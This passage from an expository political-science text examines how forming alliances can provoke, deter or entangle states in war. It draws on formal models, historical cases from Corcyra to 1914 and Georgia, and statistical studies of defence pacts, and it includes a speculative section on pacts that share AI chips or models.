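German unification in 1990 is the main example of a peaceful bargain. West Germany was already in NATO, so unification would extend the alliance to East Germany, where the Soviet Union had about 400,000 troops. In February 1990 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated that a united Germany in NATO was incompatible with Soviet aims.

American and West German negotiators then made the change smaller and slower. They accepted limits on NATO troops in the east and on nuclear weapons in Germany, gave Soviet troops more time to leave, and agreed to cap the German armed forces at 370,000. West Germany also provided large loans. Gorbachev's memoirs support the view that limiting the size and pace of the change made a settlement possible. There is less reason to think that the concessions prevented an attack, since Gorbachev repeatedly resisted his military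 officials' calls for action.

In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Russia had opposed expansion since the talks of 1990, so it had almost a decade to act, but it did not use force. Benson and Smith discuss this case only briefly. It fits their account of slow alliances, but Russia's weakness in the 1990s could explain its restraint equally well. A weak state expects little from war even before an alliance forms, so it has less to lose from the alliance. If Russia's expected payoff from war were 0.25 before the alliance expanded (w2) and 0.2 afterward (w2'), the model would produce no war at any speed of expansion, and NATO's slowness would have made no difference.

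### Alliances that met with force

In July 1954 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party said its main task against the United States was to break up two planned defence treaties, one of them with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. In September Chinese forces attacked Quemoy and other Nationalist-held islands. The United States signed the treaty with Taiwan in December anyway. This case is the clearest because the Chinese leadership stated its motive before the attack.

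The treaty was also limited. According to PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, it covered Taiwan and the Penghu Islands but not Quemoy and Matsu, and when China began a massive bombardment in 1958, it attacked only the islands the treaty excluded. PolicyEd takes this as evidence that the treaty deterred China. The attack also shows a drawback of limiting an alliance to make it less provocative, since the enemy then knows where it can attack at lower risk.

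Benson (2022), in *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit to defending Taiwan*, applies the same reasoning to Taiwan today. The United States would need time to turn a formal promise into a credible defence of an island less than 100 miles from China, and China would have an incentive to strike in the meantime.

The 2008 war in Georgia is Benson and Smith's main example of an alliance that provoked an attack. Georgia had been moving slowly towards NATO since 2003. At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, the United States pushed for a Membership Action Plan for Georgia, but Germany and France were reluctant. NATO instead promised that Georgia would become a member one day and planned to return to the question in December. Russia sent troops into Georgia in August. The promise had made membership look more certain without giving Georgia any protection, which is dangerous in their model.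 In 2011 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, said that Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia had not acted.

Russia had other motives. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, reports that Russia had been preparing for a possible war since 2006 because it did not want Georgia to retake two breakaway regions by force. It also reports that the United States and most EU countries crossed a Russian red line when they recognized Kosovo's independence in 2008, as the Bucharest promise did. The summit may therefore have affected when Russia attacked more than whether it attacked.

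Scholars disagree even more about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Barry Posen argues that Russia had strategic reasons to act before NATO came any closer, and that its military options would have worsened with time. Goldgeier and Taylor (2026) respond in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* that Ukraine was not close to joining in 2021 and that Putin wanted to control the country. If membership was that far off, r was low, and the model would predict a peaceful bargain. The model could then explain the invasion only if Russia was trying to stop something faster, such as growing military cooperation between Ukraine and NATO countries.

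These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop an alliance, but they cannot show how often that happens or whether the risk peaks at moderate speed. Benson and Smith suggest a statistical test, which would first require data on when alliances took effect rather than when members signed them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the target always sees the allies' attempt to form an alliance. In reality, it may learn of an alliance late or suspect one that does not exist. Benson and Smith represent secrecy as a very high r, because the target has little time to respond. This covers only part of the problem, because the target in their model moderates its demands once the alliance is in force, and it can do so only if it knows about the alliance. If the allies keep their secret too long, the target may make demands that it would have dropped had it known.

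The model also assumes that the protégé can divide the prize however it likes. If it can offer at most half, perhaps because the rest is its capital city, the threshold in the example falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and all but the slowest alliances become dangerous. Payments from outside the dispute raise the threshold, to 0.61 if the allies can add money worth half the prize in each period. The German loans may have helped in this way.

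The type of concession also matters. In the model, concessions do not change anyone's strength. This is roughly true of money, but a strategic island would make the target stronger in a later war, as the Finns feared in 1939.

In the model, war always blocks the alliance, but China's attack in 1954 did not. Benson and Smith say that their main results hold as long as an attack has some chance of blocking the alliance or makes it less useful. But if an attack had only an even chance of blocking the alliance, war would be worth 0.3 to the target instead of 0.4, and the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.78. Above that threshold, the risk of war would be at most 22 per cent. The Chinese attack may therefore be a poor guide to how governments behave when they think an alliance is hard to stop.

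Another simplification is that the defender knows what kind of ally it is getting. *Fighting to Be Friends* argues that when the defender has doubts, a state that wants an alliance can prove its worth by taking a hard line with the defender's enemies, even to the point of war. The main example is China's entry into the Korean War, which the article attributes largely to Mao's wish to convince Stalin that China would be a reliable ally. Here the future ally has its own reason to fight, which concessions to the target would not remove.

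Finally, only the alliance changes the balance of power in the model, whereas in a power transition the balance is already changing. If the dominant power gains an ally, the rising power can expect its own growth to offset some of the loss, which gives it a reason to wait. If the rising power gains the ally, the dominant power loses ground to both the alliance and its rival's growth. A new alliance of the same size and speed should therefore be more dangerous when the rising power gains it. The United States did not attack in 1949, but it was far stronger than the Soviet Union and China at the time. Each side may also respond to the other's alliances by forming its own, a process that *Alliance Formation in Regional Space* (2025) models as two great powers expanding in turn.

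### A pact that pools chips or models

Applying Benson and Smith's model to a technology pact is speculative, because they did not study such pacts. Suppose the dominant power and several partners agree to pool their AI chips or share their best models, and the rising power expects this to weaken its position.

The shift would equal the amount by which the pact reduced what the rising power could get from a war. It would differ from the pact's share of the world's compute, because only some of that compute would add to its members' military strength.

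How quickly a new alliance strengthened its members would depend on what they shared. The dominant power could give its partners access to an existing model within days, which would leave the rising power almost no time to respond. New chip factories take years to build, so the partners would have longer to compensate the rising power. The greatest danger would come from a pact that promised a large military advantage within a year or two, if the rising power could prepare an attack in about the same time. A cyberattack might need much less preparation than an invasion, which would make it harder for the partners to secure their advantage before the rising power attacked.

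Chips would be an obvious form of compensation, but they would strengthen the rising power, which could keep using them after the pact took effect. Rented access to data centres abroad would be closer to the temporary concessions in the model, since the partners could end it later. The rising power would know this and would want more in the meantime.

An attack would also have to be able to stop the pact. Once several governments have copies of a model, destroying one data centre achieves little. A pact that relied on a few chip factories would be easier to block, although the attacker might lose its own supply of chips.

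In the model, the power shift is permanent, but an advantage in AI might not last. If the rising power expects to match its rival's AI models within six to nine months, a pact in which the rival shares them with allies does it little long-term harm. The same pact looks much more threatening if the rising power believes that the first state to reach a certain level of AI capability will stay ahead for good.

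The two sides could easily disagree about how much the pact would lower the rising power's payoff from war. Suppose the partners think it would fall from 0.4 to 0.35, while the rising power thinks it would fall to 0.2. With d at 0.9 and r at 0.4, the partners would calculate that the rising power would accept 58 per cent of the prize. But the rising power would reject even the whole prize, and it would attack if the first attempt to put the pact into effect failed.

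## How allies draw great powers into war

Each member of an alliance has to decide how far to back the others in disputes that do not directly concern it. A state that backs its ally firmly risks entrapment in the ally's wars, while one that gives only weak support risks abandonment, because the ally may leave the alliance or stay out when war comes. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984) described this as a dilemma because reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Firmness toward an opponent reassures the ally but may encourage it to take risks, while conciliation may calm the dispute but make the ally doubt that it will get help.

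Whether a government gives an ally firm support depends on how badly it needs that ally. In an example with invented numbers, firm support raises the chance of an unwanted war from 2 to 10 per cent and lowers the chance of losing the ally from 20 to 5 per cent. If the war would do 50 units of harm, firm support adds 0.08 × 50 = 4 units to the expected harm from war. Firm support is worth giving only if losing the ally would do more than 4 / 0.15, or about 27, units of harm. A state that would face a stronger enemy alone might put that harm at 100 and accept the risk of war, while a state that could manage almost as well without the ally might put it at 10 and hold back.

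### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz described two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because the ally's defeat would leave it dangerously exposed. In buck-passing, states facing a common threat each leave the others to deal with it, hoping to save their own strength. Waltz used chain-ganging to explain 1914 and buck-passing to explain the 1930s, but his theory could not predict which mistake states would make.

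Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, suggested that whether a great power joins an ally's war depends on whether attack looks easier than defence. If attack looks easy, an enemy could defeat the ally within weeks, so its partners must join immediately and with full force. If defence looks strong, the ally can probably hold out alone. Even if it loses, the winner will be exhausted, and a state that stayed out will be in a better position than before.

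According to Christensen and Snyder, European governments misjudged whether attack or defense had the advantage before both world wars. In 1914 they expected quick victories, although the technology of the time favored defenders. By the late 1930s attack had become much easier, but leaders who remembered the trenches expected another stalemate. In 1938 Stalin offered to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. Poland lay between the Soviet and German armies, so France would have done most of the fighting. Stalin was astonished when France collapsed in 1940. Hitler had been able to take on his opponents one at a time, and had gained Czechoslovakia's heavy industry without a major war.

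Loosening alliances should therefore reduce the danger of chain-ganging but increase the danger of buck-passing. The theory also implies that a technology race could tighten alliances if governments believed that the new technology made a quick victory possible.

### When there are only two superpowers

Waltz argued that when two superpowers are far stronger than every other state, neither has to follow a reckless ally into war, because losing an ally barely changes the balance between them. He also argued that neither can leave the job of stopping the other superpower to an ally (buck-passing), because no ally could do it alone. Christensen and Snyder accept this argument but admit that the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes behaved differently, which they attribute to domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

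Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, but more frequent when the major powers were grouped into two sets of allies. Both conditions can hold at once, since two superpowers can each lead a tightly organized bloc.

Waltz's argument also assumes that no single ally is very valuable. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, objects that even a superpower may badly need an ally that controls an important strait, a large economy or a rare technology. The superpower may not need the ally's army, but it cannot let a rival gain these assets. In the earlier example of two blocs, one ally's defection raised the ratio of their strengths from 0.44 to 0.86. A dominant power that expected such a defection would have good reason to support the ally even in a dispute it considered foolish.

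### Corcyra, Corinth and Megara

Athens and Sparta were the two leading powers of Greece before the Peloponnesian War of 431 to 404 BCE, but some of the states around them were strong enough to matter. One was Corcyra, now Corfu, which was neutral until 433 BCE, when it asked Athens for an alliance while fighting Corinth, an important ally of Sparta, over a colony. Corcyra had 120 warships, according to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war, and Athens had about 300.

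The Athenians believed that war with Sparta's alliance was coming and did not want Corinth to capture Corcyra's fleet. They agreed only to a defensive alliance with Corcyra, because a full one could have obliged them to attack Corinth and break their peace treaty with Sparta. They sent ten ships, with orders to fight only if the Corinthians tried to land on Corcyra's territory. At the battle of Sybota, the Athenians held back at first but joined in when the Corcyraeans began to lose. Athens had made the alliance in its own interest, but the defensive terms did not keep it out of the fighting because it had too much at stake to let Corcyra lose.

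Corinth next urged Sparta to go to war and hinted that it might otherwise look for another ally. By then Corinth was also fighting Athens over Potidaea, a Corinthian colony that belonged to the Athenian alliance. The Spartan king Archidamus advised delay, but the assembly voted that Athens had broken the peace. Thucydides thought that fear of Athenian power influenced the Spartans more than their allies' speeches did. In Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, Rosemary Foot points out that Thucydides gives no direct evidence of this fear and also describes pressure from allies and several other grievances. The two explanations overlap, since losing Corinth would have weakened Sparta relative to Athens.

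Athens had also banned Megara, another Spartan ally, from its market and from the harbors of its empire. Spartan envoys said that lifting the ban would prevent war. The Athenian leader Pericles refused, arguing that Sparta would answer a concession with a bigger demand. He was worried about a commitment problem, much as the Finns were in 1939. Sparta raised the ban partly on Megara's behalf, but no ally forced Athens to keep it.

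Ming Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that alliances explain the Peloponnesian War better than the rise of Athens does. Alliances do explain how a quarrel over a colony drew in both leading powers, but they are harder to separate from the rise of Athens. Wan notes that Athens had turned its alliance into an empire by coercing its members. Much of the power that Sparta feared came from Athens's control over its allies.

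### The continental alliances in July 1914

The First World War is the best-known example of allies pulling one another into war. On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of the heir to its throne. Within a week, Germany, Russia and France were at war too. The table compares what their treaties required with what each state wanted for itself.

| Decision | Did a treaty require it? | The state's own interest |
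|---|---|---|
| Germany promises to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia (5–6 July) | No, the 1879 alliance covered a Russian attack | Preserving its main ally |
| Russia mobilizes in support of Serbia (30 July) | No, Russia had no defence pact with Serbia | Influence in the Balkans, after backing down in 1909 |
| Germany declares war on Russia (1 August) and France (3 August) | No, Russia had not yet attacked Austria-Hungary | A war plan that depended on defeating France first |
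| France refuses to promise neutrality (1 August) | Yes, once Germany attacked Russia | Not having to face Germany alone later |
| Italy stays neutral (early August) | Italy said its allies had no claim to help, because Austria-Hungary had attacked first | Claims on Austro-Hungarian territory |

Only France had a clear obligation to fight, and Germany attacked before France could decide whether to honor it. When Germany asked if France would stay neutral, the French premier answered that France would act according to its interests. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary but found a reason not to fight, and in 1915 it joined the other side.

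French policy before the war also suggests that the treaty mattered less than France's need for Russia. The alliance dated from 1894, yet France gave Russia very little support in the 1909 Bosnian crisis, and Russia was equally unhelpful when France confronted Germany over Morocco in 1911. Christensen and Snyder report that French leaders then feared abandonment more than entrapment. During the 1912 Balkan crisis, Raymond Poincaré promised that France would fight if Russia did, and the French war minister complained to a Russian officer that Russia was responding too weakly. Some French officials even hoped that a war would start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight.

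Russian planning changed similarly. In 1910 Russian officers wanted to finish mobilizing before they attacked Germany, even if this left France to fight alone for two weeks. They later decided that France might be beaten by then, and in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. The Germans surrounded and destroyed a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain could wait longer because the Channel protected it and it had made no binding promise to fight.

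Germany's war plan did the most to spread the First World War. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had planned to defend the border with France and fight a limited war in the east, which might have kept France out. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief of staff in 1891, thought the French would break through. He planned to defeat France first, so a war over the Balkans would immediately spread to western Europe. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary even more.

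The treaties still mattered because they shaped war plans. Germany planned to attack France largely because it expected France to help Russia. Without the Franco-Russian alliance, a war between Germany and Russia might have stayed in the east.

Tierney (2011) argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that chain-ganging did not cause the war of 1914. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had tried to explain why wars spread across Europe, not how they begin. Historians have also become less sure that Germany expected a short war, or that Austria-Hungary dragged it into the war, since Germany had encouraged its ally to act against Serbia. The evidence that allies turned a local war into a European one is much stronger than the evidence that they forced a peaceful great power to fight.

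### Counting wars with and without alliances

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Graham Allison's project at Harvard, lists 16 cases since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. In May 2026, Wan counted the cases again according to whether alliances were involved.

| | War | No war | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
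| With alliances | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Without alliances | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The difference is large, but it could easily be due to chance. If alliances had no effect and the 12 wars fell at random among the 16 cases, the ten cases with alliances would include at least nine of the wars about 12 per cent of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.12). Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent.

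Reclassifying a single case can change the result considerably. Wan does not list which cases had alliances and counts only one peaceful case among them, but two of Allison's four peaceful cases could qualify: the Cold War, and the rise of Germany since the 1990s relative to Britain and France, all three of which belong to NATO. Counting both would make it 9 wars in 11 cases with alliances and 3 in 5 without, and p would rise to 0.37. If Wan's count instead had one more war with alliances and one fewer without, p would fall to 0.06. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, France's help to Sweden against the Hapsburgs during the Thirty Years' War could be called an alliance or a subsidy.

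The choice of cases is also open to dispute. A replication study at New York University notes that Allison's project never formally defined a rising or a ruling power and relied on a single reference history where historians disagreed. Foot asks why the list leaves out Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Including it would add a peaceful case in which the two powers were allied with each other. A simple count of cases with alliances would group this case with those involving two hostile blocs, even though the alliances are very different.

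States look for allies when they expect to fight, so even a much larger sample would share a weakness of Woosang Kim's data. War led Francis I of France to build a coalition with the pope and the Ottoman sultan, after the Hapsburg emperor Charles V had defeated and captured him in 1525. Wan's table therefore only weakly supports the argument that looser alliances make war between the United States and China less likely.

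### How often allies entrap the United States

Tongfi Kim argued in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) that strong states can usually avoid fighting for reckless allies. They have more influence over a treaty's wording and can limit when they have to help. In 2020, for instance, Russia declined to defend Armenia against Azerbaijan because the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh, which their treaty did not cover. An ally that knows about such limits also has less reason to start a fight.

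Tongfi Kim uses "entanglement" for any case in which an alliance pulls a state into a conflict, and "entrapment" only for cases in which the ally's aggressive behavior is responsible. Some of the disagreement about how often allies drag states into war comes from this difference in definition.

The United States has had defence pacts with more than 60 countries since 1948. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined all 188 militarized disputes it took part in from 1948 to 2010, asking whether alliances had led it to act against its own interests. He found some evidence of such entanglement in 18 disputes, which belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. All five also had other important causes.

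Beckley also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or failed to keep a commitment. He blames most American overreach on leaders who define the national interest too broadly and underestimate what wars will cost.

Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objects that Beckley's definition of entanglement excludes one of the main ways alliances can cause wars. American officials argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to preserve their credibility with Japan and NATO. Beckley does not count this as entanglement, partly because those allies did not want the war. Lind replies that without the alliances, the United States would have had no such credibility to protect. The same concern influenced American decisions in Korea, Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis, none of which is among Beckley's five conflicts.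 Beckley closely examined only the cases that already looked like possible entanglement, so he may have missed others.

The figure of fewer than one in ten disputes is also a poor measure of the danger, because it counts a minor naval incident as much as a war. Vietnam alone could outweigh dozens of disputes in which allies played no part. Beckley's data are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out wars that American allies fought while the United States stayed at peace. Those cases would be the best evidence that the United States can avoid entrapment.

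Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and reached a conclusion between Beckley's and Lind's. They found that scholars had identified no war in which an ally emboldened by an American promise had dragged the United States into fighting. But American concern for allies' interests or for the United States' own reputation had contributed to its involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and in two Taiwan Strait crises. On this evidence, an American war with China over an ally is more likely to begin with American worries about credibility than with a reckless ally.

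Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States should have depended less on its allies than great powers in a multipolar system do, if Waltz was right. The evidence may also be a poor guide to weaker states, which have less control over their allies. In the late 1950s, many Japanese feared that American bases would draw their country into a war with the Soviet Union or China. Japan's security treaty with the United States gave it little say over how the Americans used the bases.

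### Alliances as a way to restrain allies

Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* that the United States built its alliances in East Asia partly to control governments that might start wars. After the Korean War, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, still wanted to unify the country by force, and Chiang Kai-shek hoped to retake mainland China from Taiwan. A separate treaty with each gave Washington more influence than a single regional alliance would have. South Korea agreed to leave its forces under the United Nations Command, which an American general led. Taiwan's government agreed to use force only with American consent, except in an emergency requiring self-defence.

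If Cha is right, the U.S. alliances with South Korea and Taiwan lowered the risk of war by discouraging attacks both on and by the two allies. A study of only the wars the United States fought would miss much of this benefit.

Weaker allies can also restrain stronger ones. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged the United States to make Chiang Kai-shek withdraw from islands close to the Chinese coast. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines how South Korea tried to prevent a war between the United States and North Korea during three nuclear crises between 1993 and 2018. South Korea raised objections privately in Washington, sought support from other countries and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate. Each of these steps could have made the United States doubt its ally's loyalty, so South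 Korean leaders had to keep showing that they valued the alliance.

A stronger state has difficulty restraining an ally when it cannot credibly threaten to withhold help. Onea makes this point about allies that a rival would welcome. Priebe and colleagues found that American attempts to restrain allies had a mixed record. France had a similar problem before 1914, when it was too afraid of losing Russian help against Germany to tell Russia that it would not fight over the Balkans.

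The effect of loosening an alliance depends partly on whether the weaker ally could start a war by itself. If it can't win without the stronger state, it will probably become more cautious as the promise of help weakens. If it can act alone, or expects the stronger state to step in anyway, loosening the alliance may only reduce the stronger state's influence over it. Rhee and Chiang both depended on American weapons and supplies, which gave Washington influence that it would have lost by cutting them off completely.

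## Whether defence pacts deter attack

Alliances can draw a great power into war, but they may also prevent wars, because a potential attacker has more reason to hold back if it expects to fight several states. Political scientists have tested this claim on two centuries of data. Many find that a clear promise to defend an ally makes attacks on it less likely, but the estimated effect is usually modest, and some find no effect.

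### How a pact deters

A defence pact can deter an attack by adding the ally's strength to the target's and by making it more believable that the ally will fight. In a hypothetical example, a state wants a neighbor's territory, which would be worth 100 to it. Fighting the neighbor alone, it would win with a probability of 0.6 and bear costs of 30, so attacking is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If the neighbor's ally joined in, the chance of winning would fall to 0.2 and attacking would be worth −10. If the ally joins in with probability q, attacking is worth 30 − 40q, so the pact deters only if q is above 0.75. If a stronger ally would cut the attacker's chance of winning to 0.1, a q above 0.6 would be enough.

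Strength can therefore make up for some doubt about an ally's reliability. Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors found a similar trade-off in data for 1816 to 2000. According to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), an ally's strength matters more for deterrence when the ally and the target disagree about foreign policy, and agreement matters more when the ally is weak.

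The written promise raises q. If the ally would gain 20 from saving the neighbor but lose 30 by fighting, it will stay out, and the attacker can predict this. But if breaking a public promise would also lose the ally 15 in trust among its other partners, it will fight, because fighting leaves it 10 worse off and staying out leaves it 15 worse off.

Allies can also train and plan together in peacetime, which makes their help both more effective and more believable. Leeds and her co-authors found that a state whose alliance required a high level of military coordination was 23 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarized dispute than one whose alliance required little. (A militarized dispute is an incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few of them become wars.)

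A model that Alastair Smith published in 1995 also considers how the target reacts. As Benson (2011) explains in *Unpacking Alliances*, a target that expects help is more likely to resist, so a challenger has less to gain by threatening it. A promise to support an ally's own attacks instead makes the victim more likely to give in, which encourages the ally to attack.

### Why allied states can fight more often

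In 1981 Jack Levy examined the alliances of the great powers since 1495 and found that, except in the nineteenth century, war followed most of them within five years. He did not conclude that the alliances had caused the wars. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell 2019) notes his warning that alliances and wars may influence each other. As in Kim's data, the threat of war may have come first and led states to seek allies.

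The table shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. It covers 15,000 invented pairs, each with a possible attacker and a possible target. A pact halves the target's risk at both levels of danger.

| Danger to the target | Pairs without a pact | Attacks | Rate | Pairs with a pact | Attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| High | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
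| All pairs | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% | 5,000 | 205 | 4.1% |

Targets with pacts still suffer attacks more than twice as often overall as targets without them, because four-fifths of those with pacts were already in high danger. A researcher who could not measure that danger would conclude that pacts cause wars.

Pacts can also look more effective than they are, because governments that fear entrapment may prefer allies who are unlikely to need help. If pacts had no effect, the risk of attack might be 1 per cent for targets in low danger and 10 per cent for those in high danger, with or without a pact. If 90 per cent of the targets with pacts were in low danger, but only half of those without, the attack rates would be 1.9 per cent with a pact and 5.5 per cent without. Pacts would then appear to cut the risk by about two-thirds.

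Researchers can correct for the parts of a threat that they can measure, such as military strength and distance. A government's intentions are much harder to measure, as is an ally's reliability, which Smith also studied. Attackers tend to pick targets whose allies they expect to stay out, so the alliances that end up in wars are often the weak ones, while those that deter best leave no record of an attack.

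### What the allies promise

Some of the early disagreement arose because researchers counted every kind of alliance together. In 2003 Leeds separated alliances by their terms, using data for 1816 to 1944. Challenges were less common when an ally had promised to defend the target, and more common when an ally had promised the challenger that it would join an attack or stay neutral.

Benson thought that even these categories were too broad. Three agreements accounted for 39 per cent of the pre-1945 observations of offensive alliances in the dataset Leeds used, and for 60 per cent of the disputes that members of such alliances started. One was the 1939 Pact of Steel, in which Germany and Italy promised to support each other in any war. Another was an 1856 agreement by which Austria, France and Britain meant to protect the settlement of the Crimean War.

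Benson sorted 319 alliance commitments from 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by what would oblige the members to fight. Each observation covered one possible attacker and one possible target in one year, as is common in this research. Benson compared states that had such commitments with states that did not.

| What members promise | Share of commitments | Relation to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| To fight beside the ally in any war | 10% | A member is 249% more likely to start a dispute |
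| To use force if an opponent rejects a stated demand | 6% | No clear relation |
| To protect the ally, with freedom to strike first | 20% | Violent attacks on members can become more likely |
| To defend the ally once an opponent attacks | 44% | Disputes against members are 18% less likely |
| To defend the ally, with a way out | 20% | No fall in violent attacks on members |

An 18 per cent reduction is small for a treaty whose main purpose is to prevent attacks. If a state had a 5 per cent chance of facing a dispute each year, the pact would lower that chance to 4.1 per cent. Over twenty years, its chance of facing at least one dispute would fall from 64 to 57 per cent. Much of the reduction was in disputes without violence. Minor powers with a major-power ally benefited most clearly, as they rarely suffered violent attacks.

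Many American treaties belong in the last row. The 1954 treaty with Taiwan, for example, committed each side to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which could leave the decision to Congress. The Triple Alliance also belongs there because it covered only unprovoked attacks, which gave Italy its excuse to stay neutral in 1914. Benson's result suggests that such promises deter poorly, but governments may choose cautious wording where war already looks likely, which could partly explain the result. The same problem affects the third row. Britain signed its treaty with Poland a week before the German invasion of 1939, too late for the treaty to have caused the danger.

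### The dispute over defence pacts

Johnson and Leeds made the best-known case for deterrence in 2011, using data from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that countries with defence pacts faced fewer attacks and were no more likely to attack others. The second finding is evidence against the worry that a promise of protection makes allies reckless.

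Johnson and Leeds counted only pacts that could influence the possible attacker, leaving out, for example, secret pacts and pacts that did not apply to attacks by that state. Miles Williams, who lists their rules in a textbook chapter, *Alliances and War*, ran a simpler test on the years 1816 to 2014. Williams counted almost any defence pact that a state had with a third country and found no clear effect on whether the state attacked or was attacked. Williams suspects that the crude measure explains this result, since a pact that covers only attacks by one enemy gives other states no reason to hold back.

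Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the deterrence finding in 2015 with a study of defensive alliances formed between 1816 and 2000. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), both disputes and wars became more likely after new alliances before 1945. In the nuclear era, new alliances were followed by fewer disputes but not fewer wars. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for threatened states' tendency to seek allies, but acknowledged that they had not fully succeeded and could not show cause and effect.

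Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result survived many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues had made. They argued that the change that mattered was unsuitable for testing deterrence, though it might suit a test of whether alliances are a step toward war.

Both findings could be correct, because an alliance may provoke attack while it is being formed and deter it once it is in force. Members feel most threatened in the months around a signing, and in Benson and Smith's model this is also when an opponent has most reason to attack before the alliance takes effect. A pact that has been in force for thirty years no longer poses that danger. A study of new alliances will therefore give more weight to provocation, and less to deterrence, than a study of all the years in which pacts are in force.

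James Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) reanalyzed the data from both sides of the debate. It found signs that alliances provoke only where the two opposing sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter where they have one. One possible explanation is that an established enemy learns little from a new alliance against it, whereas a state with no such history may see one as a sudden hostile turn. If Morrow is right, a dominant power would take less risk by strengthening an old alliance against a familiar rival than by building one against a state that is not yet an opponent.

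Campbell estimated two equations together, one for whether the target has a defence pact and one for whether the challenger starts a dispute, to allow for unmeasured causes that affect both. Using data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000, Campbell found that pacts neither deterred nor provoked disputes.

The method requires a variable that affects whether a state has allies but has no separate effect on whether others attack it. Campbell used infant mortality, reasoning that a government under pressure to spend on public services may rely on allies for defence. The choice is questionable because a country with high infant mortality may also be poor and badly governed, which could make it a tempting target. Campbell controlled for income and recent civil wars to reduce this problem. Finding no effect also does not show that there is none, especially if pacts deter attack in some situations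 and provoke it in others.

Williams, who notes that another study tried to resolve the debate in 2025, still regards it as unsettled.

### After deterrence fails

Pacts also affect what happens once a dispute has begun. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford, 2022) argues that signs of an unreliable ally invite challenges but also make the challenged state more willing to concede. Loosening a pact could therefore lead to more disputes but make each one less likely to become a war, because the weaker ally would concede more.

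A firm pact could still calm a crisis if the stronger ally used its influence. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, studied 792 observations of how individual states reacted to international crises from 1918 to 2016, and found that weaker states were less likely to respond with military action if they had a defence pact with a major power. The effect appeared mainly during the Cold War, when many smaller allies depended on a superpower for economic aid as well as protection.

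### Alliances as a step toward war

According to the steps-to-war explanation, states can bring a war closer through measures meant to protect themselves. Two rivals with an unresolved dispute, typically over territory, look for allies and build up their forces. Each side sees the other's precautions as hostile, and one crisis follows another. Vasquez argued in 1993 that an alliance by itself might calm a situation but often leads the opponent to form a counteralliance. Both sides then have more military power and are less sure who would fight whom.

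In a 2008 book, Paul Senese and Vasquez applied this argument to rivals and concluded that alliances can intensify their crises. Earlier work by Douglas Gibler and Vasquez found great-power alliances especially dangerous in unresolved territorial disputes. These conclusions seem to conflict with Morrow's finding that alliances deter where the two sides have a history of conflict. This may be partly because Morrow looked at whether disputes begin, while the steps-to-war argument is largely about how they get worse.

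Pacts could reduce the number of disputes and still lead to more wars, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If 100 disputes occur without pacts and 5 per cent become wars, there are five wars. If pacts reduce the disputes to 82, as Benson's estimate would imply, but counteralliances raise the share that become wars to 7 per cent, there would be nearly six. Leeds and Johnson accept that deterrence is compatible with parts of the steps-to-war argument.

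Vasquez assembled the original explanation from the findings of the Correlates of War project and called it an artificial construct based on generalizations from the evidence. The wars that suggested the pattern can't also serve as an independent test of it.

### Networks of alliances

A pact between two countries also affects every other country, so Jackson and Nei (2014) modelled whole alliance networks in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*. In their model, a country and any of its allies can attack a target, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times the defenders', so a γ above 1 favours defence.

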